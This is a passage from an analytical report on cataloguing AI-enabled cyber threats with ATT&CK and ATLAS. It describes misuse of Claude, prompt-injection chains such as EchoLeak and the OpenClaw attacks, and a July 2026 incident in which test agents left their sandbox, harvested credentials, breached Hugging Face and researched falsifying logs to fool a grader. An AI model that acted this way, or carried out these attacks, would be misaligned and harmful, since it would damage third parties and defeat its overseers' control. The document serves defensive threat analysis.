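Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed data on this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

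They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score adds up three components: the actor's profile (how threatening the actor seems), how much the model contributed, and the impact (whether the damage has already happened or is only possible).

Security analysts more often multiply, calculating risk as threat times vulnerability times impact. Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one necessary ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention, and a single zero can exclude an account that does. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no hostile intent, so the product would be zero, although the exploit is real. In another, someone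 with clear malicious intent builds working malware but has no known victim yet, so the product would again be zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that each component runs from 0 to 10 and the malware author gets 9 for profile, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. The product is 0, while the sum is 17 out of 30. Adding the scores keeps the case visible, but the total doesn't show how much each component contributed, since an account with 6, 6 and 5 also gets 17. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an inventory that includes ARiES scores should not present them as likelihoods.

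The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain part of this rise. The risk score also includes the model's contribution, so a more capable Claude could raise it even if the attackers stayed the same, which would still be bad for defenders.

Most accounts used the model for preparation. About 69% developed tools such as malware, and 84% used techniques for evading defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. The scoring method may partly explain this association, because Guru and colleagues give lateral movement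 one of the highest risk weights.

Skill was a weak marker. To avoid circular reasoning, Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score before comparing the two, and found that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in what remained (r = 0.28). The number of techniques an actor used was about as weak a marker (r = 0.27). The median account used 16, a range that they say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier. The choice of product did not separate the accounts either, since 80% of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and those restricted to the chat or programming interface had similar risk profiles.

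This supports leaving skill out of the scoping rule, but one company's banned accounts can support only so much:

- They exclude attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used other companies' models or ran open ones on their own machines.
- An account is not a person. One attacker can open several accounts, and several people can share one.
- The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to code, so brief or well-disguised activity is probably underrepresented.
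- They could observe what people asked Claude to do, which may be a small part of an operation. An attacker who moved through a network with ordinary tools would not count among the 54.

Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a set of accounts selected for their detail can't establish that. The accounts also can't show who attacks AI agents, because almost everyone in them was using an AI system against somebody else. For the recruiter's company, the study is evidence about what its attackers could do with a model's help. If the company rented its agent out, the study would also be evidence about malicious users.

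### Two campaigns and the question of who was behind them

GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got the maximum ARiES score of 100. The actor compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used and fewer than several low-risk ones did.

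The difference was in how the actor used the model. It connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools, so the model could run commands itself and choose the next step from the results, rather than suggest commands for a person to type. ATT&CK has no identifier for this kind of orchestration. An inventory can record it as part of an actor's capability by noting how many attack stages the actor can hand over to software. Guru and colleagues' profile of GTG-1002 doesn't name a state, but a defender could still write a good inventory entry from it.

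The attacks on Taiwan's government in July 2026 are harder to code because the most striking claims do not come from the government. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports the official account, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs published on 13 August. The ministry's monitoring units detected attacks on government agencies in July, and its cyber security institute issued warnings from 20 July. The attacks came from overseas and combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program. The ministry did not mention China, and said the affected agencies had dealt with the problem.

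A day earlier, the Israeli security company Dream had published a much more dramatic account. It said a team of agents had spent four days extracting scores of officials' passwords, stealing personnel records and scanning a nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. Dream said it had recovered the agents' complete workspace, but it declined to share the data with Reuters or to name the government. The *Financial Times* identified the targets as Taiwanese.

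The two versions of events soon merged. Tenable says the ministry confirmed that agents had mapped 21 systems, compromised 85 accounts and taken more than 2,564 personnel records. Neither Blanchard and Satter nor Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) attributes such figures to the ministry. Focus Taiwan attributes the account and record counts to the *Financial Times* and Dream.

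The link to China is weaker still. Tenable reports that the operators' messages were in simplified Chinese and that the targets matched known Chinese intelligence priorities, but adds that all the technical evidence comes from Dream. Its analysts considered a state, a contractor close to a state and a false flag, and thought a contractor or a patriotic hacker was slightly more likely than a state.

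An inventory entry could therefore record as officially confirmed that overseas attackers used agents alongside manual work against government bodies. It should cite Dream as the source for the scale and list the sponsor as "unknown", a value STIX provides for such cases. Most of the attributes that matter for choosing defences are available without knowing the sponsor. Tenable also describes a separate individual, apparently working alone in Zhuhai, China, who built similar tooling from one of the same open-source frameworks, so good tools are weak evidence that a government is involved.

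People still made the important choices in the Taiwan campaign, unlike in the next case. Cris Thomas, a security researcher whom Blanchard and Satter interviewed about the campaign, pointed out that someone had to pick the target and set the objective.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

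| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 6–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the affected system and restarts its tests; agents set up a new shared message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posts them |
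| 11–12 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through several clusters |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster; an alert leads OpenAI to the activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

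Most of these dates come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI's detailed account from August 2026. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who led the July investigation did not know how significant these findings were.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and went to the police. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its July announcement that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services and used two of the accounts to relay traffic or store data. OpenAI quarantined the main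 model and delayed some of its training runs. The incident counts as a realized harm in the inventory, and the victim had no part in the test.

Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

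Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a grader they believed would check their work, whereas OpenAI had first said that they wanted solutions to the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would check how they had got them. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave information about the grader, or access to it, as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how agents got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

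The agents wrote many times in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside the task. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would be social engineering. These objections rarely changed what the group did. In one trace, an agent acknowledged that attacking external systems was outside the intended scope and concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

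These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues had so much text to get through that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They spot-checked its work and found errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Actor or accident?

Hugging Face described an "agentic attacker" on 16 July, and five days later it turned out that no person had intended an attack. Should an inventory list an agent like this with criminals and states, or with sources of accidental harm?

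The first argument for classifying the breach as accidental harm is that no party was hostile. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Willison (2026) calls the event an "accidental cyberattack". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Threats of prosecution or sanctions do not deter an agent, and there is nobody to name as the attacker. Classifying the breach as accidental also directs attention to causes that the operator can remove. This matters because, as Wang and colleagues found, most harmful agent incidents have no attacker.

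The strongest evidence for this view is that the agents mostly discussed tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by these models, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Setting impossible tasks and leaving a security gap open is an ordinary human mistake.

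However, the agents' behaviour looks very little like an accident. They searched for weaknesses, divided up the work, kept going for days and researched ways to falsify their own logs, although the traces that Wijk and colleagues read suggest the aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. Backups, which protect against accidental deletion, don't stop a program that keeps looking for another way in. Hugging Face had to detect, contain and evict the agents just as it would have if a criminal had started them. Tenable groups escaped agents with human attackers because, it argues, they pose the same risk to other organisations.

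That argument works for the victim but less well for the operator. OpenAI could change the tasks, the permissions and the training, whereas Hugging Face could change only its own defences. Bouke has a formula that separates some of these levers. The probability that an agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope on a given attempt is

e = a × b,

where a is the probability that it tries and b is the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Applied to whole runs, a is 0.92, b is about 0.13, and their product is 0.12. An operator who looked only at the 12% might think the model was well behaved, when in fact the environment had stopped it 20 times.

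Incident reports usually can't provide these numbers. Bouke audited 22 incidents in which agents went beyond their limits and found that the environment had failed to block the effect in 20 of them. But a report normally describes the attempt that succeeded and omits the ones that failed, so this figure doesn't show how often environments block such effects.

NIST's threat source categories don't clearly cover AI agents. Its accidental sources are people, and its structural sources include software that fails outside its expected conditions. An agent fits the structural category somewhat better, but the guide's examples, such as operating systems and disks, don't search for passwords as an agent might.

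The classification should probably depend on whose inventory it is. An operator should list its own agent among the sources that have no adversary, because a threat actor, in the narrow sense chosen earlier, is a person, group or organisation. The entry should still record the agent's capability, resources and access as carefully as it would for a human attacker. Everyone else should list an outside agent that can reach an entry point as an actor to defend against, with its intent recorded as "unknown". If someone turns out to have directed the agent, that person or group should be listed as the actor and the agent as their tool.

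Suppose the recruiter's agent has to book an interview in a calendar that it can't open, and an administrator's password is in a shared folder. The trigger is an impossible task, the vulnerability is the exposed password, and no adversary is involved. One remedy is to remove the password, which lowers b. Another is to let the agent report that the job can't be done. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. Giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a human cut its cheating rate on these tasks from 54% to 9%. The agent's operator can add this option, but a company affected by the agent's actions has to assume that the option is missing.

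## Cataloguing attack tactics and techniques

Inventories are easier to compare if they all use the same names in the technique field. For intrusions into ordinary computer networks, security teams usually take the names from ATT&CK. ATLAS, which MITRE began building with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020, provides names for attacks on AI systems. An inventory for an agent will probably need both ATT&CK and ATLAS.

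### How the two matrices work

Each catalogue is a matrix in which each column is a tactic and the cells below it are the techniques used to carry it out. A technique can appear in several columns, and a real attack can skip columns or return to them.

The applicant who hides an instruction in a CV shows how the levels fit together:

- The tactic is Execution, which here means getting the agent to carry out the applicant's instruction.
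- The technique is LLM Prompt Injection.
- The sub-technique, a narrower version of the technique, is Indirect.
- The procedure is what this particular applicant did, namely adding a hidden line that tells the system to approve the candidate.
- A mitigation is a control that makes the technique harder or less harmful. One that ATLAS lists is to restrict which tools an agent may call while it handles untrusted data.
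- A case study sets out a whole attack in order, with a tactic and a technique for each step.

ATT&CK is much larger. Version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its matrix for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATT&CK has entries for attacker groups and their campaigns instead of case studies.

ATLAS has 16 tactics. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training site CyberDefenders, 14 come from ATT&CK and two are new. The first new tactic, AI Model Access, covers how an attacker gets to the model, from sending it queries to holding a copy of its weights. The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation, such as the work Microsoft's red team did on a copy of an internal model in a 2020 exercise. The team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, queried the model until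 it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and then used those inputs against the original.

### From a report to a case study

On 25 January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reported that anyone on the internet could open hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, the open-source agent program. An analyst turns a report like this into a case study by splitting the account into steps, choosing a tactic and a technique for each, and describing the procedure. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, displays the case study for this event. It has ten steps and ten techniques, and two of the steps fall under the tactic Credential Access. It also names O'Reilly as the researcher and has the type "exercise", so a reader can tell that no criminal was involved.

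A catalogue usually gains a new technique when a step in an attack has no good match among the existing ones. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, contributed a case study on SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators sent commands to infected computers through OpenAI's Assistants API, so the traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. The case led to a new technique, AI Service API, which covers the use of such services as a hidden channel.

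Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS through submission forms, part of a recent overhaul described in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS doesn't seem to require a minimum number of incidents to add a technique. Its lowest level of evidence requires only that the technique worked in research, so a single good experiment could in principle be enough.

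### Three levels of evidence

Since version 5.0.0, from September 2025, ATLAS has given each technique a "maturity". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

These levels help a team with limited time decide what to fix first. If the recruiter's company can fix only three things this month, it would be sensible to start with techniques that attackers have already used, unless one that is only feasible threatens something much more valuable.

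ATLAS assigns a level to each technique, but an inventory entry is about one system. MITRE rates sending data out through an agent's tools as realized because someone has done it somewhere, but that doesn't mean anyone has done it to the recruiter's agent or any product like it. The evidence field should therefore record the technique's ATLAS level and the best evidence for the particular entry separately.

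"Realized" also has a narrower meaning in ATLAS, where it covers only techniques that threat actors have used, than in "realized harm". In February 2026 MITRE still rated Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation as "demonstrated", although Replit's agent had deleted a production database seven months earlier. The rating fits the definition, because no threat actor caused the deletion. But a team that sorted its list by maturity would rank data destruction, which has already happened, below techniques that may have been used only once.

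A technique reaches the top level after a single use anywhere, so the levels can't distinguish a rare technique from one used daily. They also depend on what victims notice. An attack through an agent's memory leaves little evidence in any one session, so it could stay at "demonstrated" long after criminals had started using it.

### The techniques added for agents

ATLAS also first covered agents as a separate subject in version 5.0.0. MITRE and Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques, drawn from a matrix of attacks on agents that Zenity's researchers maintained. More followed in early 2026, and MITRE then moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

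| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's update page and the second from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. The May 2026 counts of tactics and techniques come from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of MITRE's data file, and the count of case studies comes from CyberDefenders. MITRE (2026) has since published release 2026.07, so the current numbers may be higher.

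Published counts for ATLAS often disagree because people count different things. EC-Council, a training body, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, a figure that appears to include the 101 techniques and their sub-techniques. Anyone who quotes a count should name the ATLAS release and say whether the count includes sub-techniques.

The number of techniques grew by about half in eight months. Some of the growth comes from naming things people already did, and some from a MITRE project with 16 member organisations that set out to expand the catalogue, so the increase doesn't measure how many new methods attackers invented. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

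Most of the agent techniques fall into six groups.

| Group | Main ATLAS techniques | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Clickbait | Gets the agent to follow hostile text, or lures a browsing agent into a harmful click |
| Abused tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes the agent use a tool it already has, for instance to delete files |
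| Poisoned memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants text that affects the rest of a conversation or later sessions |
| Harvested credentials | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting; AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Finds passwords in the agent's settings, in documents it searches or in services its tools can reach |
| Poisoned tools | AI Supply Chain Compromise; AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Supplies a malicious tool, or plants bad data where a sound tool will fetch it |
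| Data sent out through legitimate actions | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Hides stolen data in an ordinary email, document or customer record |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. Employees sometimes leave passwords in these documents, so an attacker who can query the agent may get a password by asking for it, without breaking into the system that stores it.

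The last group is difficult to detect because the harmful action looks like the agent's normal work. The recruiter's agent emails people all day from an account that is allowed to send email. A message containing forty applicants' home addresses goes through the same server as an interview invitation, so a monitor that checks only the sender and route would not flag it.

Other techniques help the attacker prepare. Zenity describes how adversaries may look for an agent's data sources, tools and activation triggers (the events that make it start work). Someone who learns that the recruiter's agent opens every attachment sent to a certain address knows where to send the CV. A company can probably give these techniques lower priority if its agent's tools and triggers are already public, since an attacker has little left to discover.

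### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good event to map because Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in detail the attack chain that the security company Aim Labs found. The attacker was an outsider who couldn't query Copilot but could email an employee. For the attack to work, the employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

Reddy and Gujral match the steps to OWASP's lists of security risks and to NIST's security controls. The ATLAS names below are therefore an interpretation, and another analyst could reasonably choose some of them differently.

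| Step | Tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails an employee, with instructions for Copilot in the text | Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application |
| The text reads like ordinary business mail, so Microsoft's injection filter misses it | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| The employee asks Copilot a question; Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
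| Copilot picks out sensitive details from internal material that the employee may read | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases |
| Copilot's answer includes a web address containing those details, which the employee's software contacts automatically | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering |

A stranger obtains confidential data as a result, which is not clear from the technique names alone. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had no obvious reason to suspect that an outsider had influenced the answer.

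In the last step, Copilot wrote an answer, and the program that displayed the answer made the request that leaked the data. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation doesn't fit this step, because Copilot didn't call a tool to send it. The choice of technique affects the defence. Blocking the display program from contacting outside addresses would have stopped this leak, but requiring a person to approve each tool call would not.

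Mapping the attack also shows where a defender could have stopped it, since every step had to succeed. Microsoft had controls at several steps: the filter on incoming text, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the software could load images. The attack got past all three, the last by going through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Without the automatic request, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link, making the attack much less dangerous. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents before either reaches the model. This would act earlier in the chain, although the model might still confuse the two.

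The evidence for EchoLeak is a demonstrated attack, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation by real attackers. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and it became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" refers to the product, but someone who reads only the title could easily record it as a realized harm.

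### What four attacks on OpenClaw had in common

EchoLeak is a single attack path through one product. In February 2026, MITRE compared four cases of attacks on the same agent, OpenClaw, from a ten-day period to find the techniques they shared (MITRE, 2026). OpenClaw suited this comparison well because it was popular and ran on users' own computers with broad permissions.

| Date in 2026 | Way in | What followed |
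|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control panels open to the internet | The researcher could read credentials for connected services and, by typing into the chat window, take full control of the container in which the agent ran |
| 26 January | A malicious "skill", an add-on from a public registry | A prompt hidden in the skill led to code running on the user's system |
| 1 February | A link to a malicious web page | The page changed the agent's settings, and the attack broke out of the sandbox onto the user's computer |
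| 3 February | Instructions hidden in a web page | The agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions in its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending commands |

MITRE's analysts mapped each case to ATLAS and drew the steps as a single graph. Techniques that appeared in several attack paths were candidates for attention. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques".

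This method is useful, and a company could repeat it with its own incidents and test results. One control at a shared step may block several attacks, which is a better reason to choose it than the publicity an attack received.

"Chokepoint" is not quite accurate here, because not every path runs through the step. In MITRE's summary of the 1 February attack, a web page changes the agent's settings directly, without prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against injection would have left that path open. Because a very common technique can still be easy to bypass, a team that draws such a graph should check which paths remain after it removes a step.

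Shared steps can also be the ones with the fewest known remedies. MITRE listed mitigations for most techniques in the report, but marked changes to the agent's configuration "Still Under Investigation". This gap is serious because an attacker who can change the settings can switch off other protections. In the 1 February case, those protections included the setting that makes OpenClaw ask the user before it acts. This suggests that a confirmation step should run where the agent's own settings can't disable it.

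The report also pairs each technique with the OpenClaw feature that makes it possible. An inventory needs this detail because a name such as "AI Agent Context Poisoning" doesn't explain why the attack works. In this case, the attack was possible because OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

MITRE's claims about likelihood are weaker. Sundar's title refers to the "likeliest" techniques, and the report uses maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. But all four cases were findings or demonstrations by researchers, who tend to try what is new, quick to show and easy to explain. These cases can show how OpenClaw fails, but they provide almost no evidence of how often criminals attack it. The malicious skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, but the researchers had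 exploited flaws in the registry to make it look trustworthy, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people a less skilful attacker would reach.

MITRE also describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", which is probably too strong. Any agent with a settings file, a memory and a public registry of add-ons could suffer much the same attacks, and the September 2025 release of ATLAS already included memory poisoning.

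### One event, several mappings

Published mappings of the same incident are often inconsistent. EchoLeak has at least two, which differ sharply from each other and from the table above.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists techniques including prompt injection, memory poisoning and a malicious link that the user opens. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* assigns a single ATT&CK technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

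Some of this is legitimate disagreement. Servtep's choice makes sense if the emphasis is on an outsider getting in through a service that accepts outside input, but less sense if "public-facing" means that outsiders can use the application, since only employees could query Copilot.

Aviatrix's list is harder to defend. EchoLeak was notable because nobody had to open a link, and in Reddy and Gujral's account Copilot retrieved the malicious text from an email, so the attack did not depend on the agent's memory. Aviatrix also marks EchoLeak as exploited in the wild, but the public vulnerability record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists exploitation as "none", which agrees with Microsoft.

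Errors like these matter when someone counts techniques across many events. If a library imported Aviatrix's labels, its count of memory attacks would include an event that didn't involve memory. A simple precaution is to extend the Agent Incident Registry's quotation rule to techniques by storing the source sentence that justifies each one next to it.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the categories overlap. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE uses identical wording for the vulnerability behind three techniques: the agent executes instructions it receives through search results, messages or add-ons. Two of these techniques belong to Initial Access and the third to Execution, so an analyst classifying a single hostile web page could choose any or all of them. Changing an agent's configuration also fits more than one category. Zenity stresses in its definition that the change persists, while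 MITRE files the technique under Defense Evasion because the change can disable security features, though an attacker can want both effects.

MITRE also revises its categories. Its *Updates* (2026) explains that version 19 of ATT&CK, released in April 2026, split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers hiding from working defences, and Defense Impairment covers breaking them. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that some techniques appear under both. The split is an improvement, since the two tactics call for different responses, but it complicates comparisons over time. For example, Anthropic's study of banned accounts used version 18, so its figure for defence evasion has no direct equivalent in the current matrix. An inventory should therefore record the ATT&CK version along with each identifier.

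### Behaviour that no technique captures

A matrix describes an attack as a set of steps, but it has no natural place to record how those steps connect. When AI agents are involved, those connections can be the most important fact about the attack.

Two intrusions can have identical technique lists but differ in speed and in how the attacker responds to failure. Suppose a person and an AI agent each scan a network, steal a password and copy a database. The person takes two weeks and stops at night, while the agent finishes in an hour and tries another route whenever something fails. A defender who reviews alerts every morning has a chance of stopping only the person.

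Because of the same gap, Guru and colleagues could match every recorded action in the espionage campaign GTG-1002 to an ATT&CK category but had no identifier for its orchestration. ATT&CK version 20 has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, so part of the gap may have closed.

Adding a technique called "autonomous chaining" would help people search for such attacks, but it would fit awkwardly among techniques because chaining, like speed and how often a human intervenes, is a property of the whole attack. It seems better to record these properties in separate fields of the inventory entry, such as the time from initial access to damage and the number of times a person intervened. Those fields would remain useful even if most attackers start using agents and the label no longer distinguishes between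 them.

Both matrices also assume an adversary. When an agent deletes a database during routine work, the entry's technique field should be "none", as it was for the recruiter's test on the live database. Classifying the event as Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation would wrongly imply an attack and might lead defenders to search for an attacker.

### Extend ATT&CK or keep separate matrices?

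Putting agent techniques into ATT&CK has good practical reasons behind it. Many attacks on AI systems begin or end as ordinary intrusions, and an investigator would rather follow the whole chain in one catalogue. ATT&CK is also tied to far more defensive work than ATLAS, and version 20 has 703 detection strategies for company networks. Adding a technique to ATT&CK also brings it to people who may never open ATLAS.

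None of the techniques in the OpenClaw report's table falls under AI Model Access or AI Attack Staging, ATLAS's two original tactics, which CyberDefenders considers the most important for defending AI. They all fall under tactics that ATLAS took from ATT&CK, such as Persistence and Exfiltration. MITRE doesn't make this argument, and the report covers only one product, but the table suggests that attackers want the same things from an agent as from any other computer and get them in different ways. If so, agent techniques would fit into ATT&CK more easily than attacks on image classifiers did.

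ATT&CK has begun to include attacks on AI systems. One entry, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes how some adversaries use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

The case for separate matrices rests mostly on update speed and standards of evidence. ATT&CK had two major releases in 2026, in April and October, while ATLAS now updates monthly, and MITRE published its OpenClaw report six days after the last of the four attacks. ATT&CK draws mainly on what real attackers have done. An attack like EchoLeak, which researchers found and Microsoft fixed before anyone is known to have used it, fits better in a catalogue that accepts demonstrations, so that defenders can prepare for it before there is a victim.

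Maintainers of a smaller matrix can also test categories before other frameworks adopt them. Zenity's research group, Zenity Labs, describes how techniques from its own matrix moved into ATLAS, along with a case study in which an outsider uses Copilot to replace a supplier's bank details with false ones. Zenity sells products for defending against agent attacks, so it has a commercial interest in making them look like a distinct field. MITRE's review provides some protection against this, and the definitions are public, so anyone can check whether a technique differs from existing ones.

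MITRE describes the two catalogues as complementary. The simplest arrangement for an inventory is to use ATLAS for steps that go through the model, its memory or its tools, and ATT&CK for everything else. The exposed OpenClaw panels would need both, because an attacker first has to find an open service on the internet, which is conventional reconnaissance, and then interacts with the agent.

Neither matrix is meant to describe everything about an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy that NIST published in November, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is a better starting point for working out what an attacker would need to know to poison a model's training data. A sequence of tactics and techniques is more useful to a defender who is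 reconstructing an incident and trying to predict what the intruder is likely to do next.

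## Cataloguing vulnerabilities in agent systems

The same technique can be harmless against one agent and disastrous against another, so the inventory's vulnerability field records why it would work in a particular system. Two long-established catalogues help to fill in that field. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists flaws in named products, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness.

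### What fits CVE and CWE

CVE Numbering Authorities, often the product's own vendor, decide what gets a CVE number. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each CVE record must give the flaw's type or cause, preferably as a CWE entry.

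Suppose the recruiter's agent runs on a commercial server that accepts commands from anyone who can connect, without checking who they are or what they may do. This flaw fits both catalogues well, because the vendor can add the missing checks and everyone who runs the product needs to know about it. CWE lists the failure to check what users may do as Missing Authorization, one of 17 entries in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection from April 2026. Thirteen of the 17 are general software weaknesses, and MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately describe flaws of this kind.

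A model that strangers can manipulate with text fits less well. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, attributes the weakness to how the product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. But if David C is right, no way of building a prompt fully solves this. The entry's guidance, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) reproduces in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, adds that the root cause may be a different weakness if the prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. That describes most indirect injection, so CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for the hidden text in a CV.

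MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses they exploit. CWE 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, lets editors mark two weaknesses as overlapping and assign guidance to phases of an AI system's life cycle. This should make the entries more precise, but someone still has to identify the weakness behind each attack.

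An agent with too much authority is also hard to catalogue. CWE lists "Excessive Agency" as another term for Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, which means running at a higher privilege level than the job requires. That definition fits an agent that logs in as an administrator when an ordinary account would do, but it fits the recruiter's agent less well, because that agent needs permission to send email and can still send the wrong one. The company that runs the agent usually grants this authority itself, so there may be no defective product to assign a vulnerability identifier to.

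### The current rules for AI

The CVE rules have no exemption for AI. A numbering authority must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and AI is one of the examples given. Several general rules have important consequences for agents:

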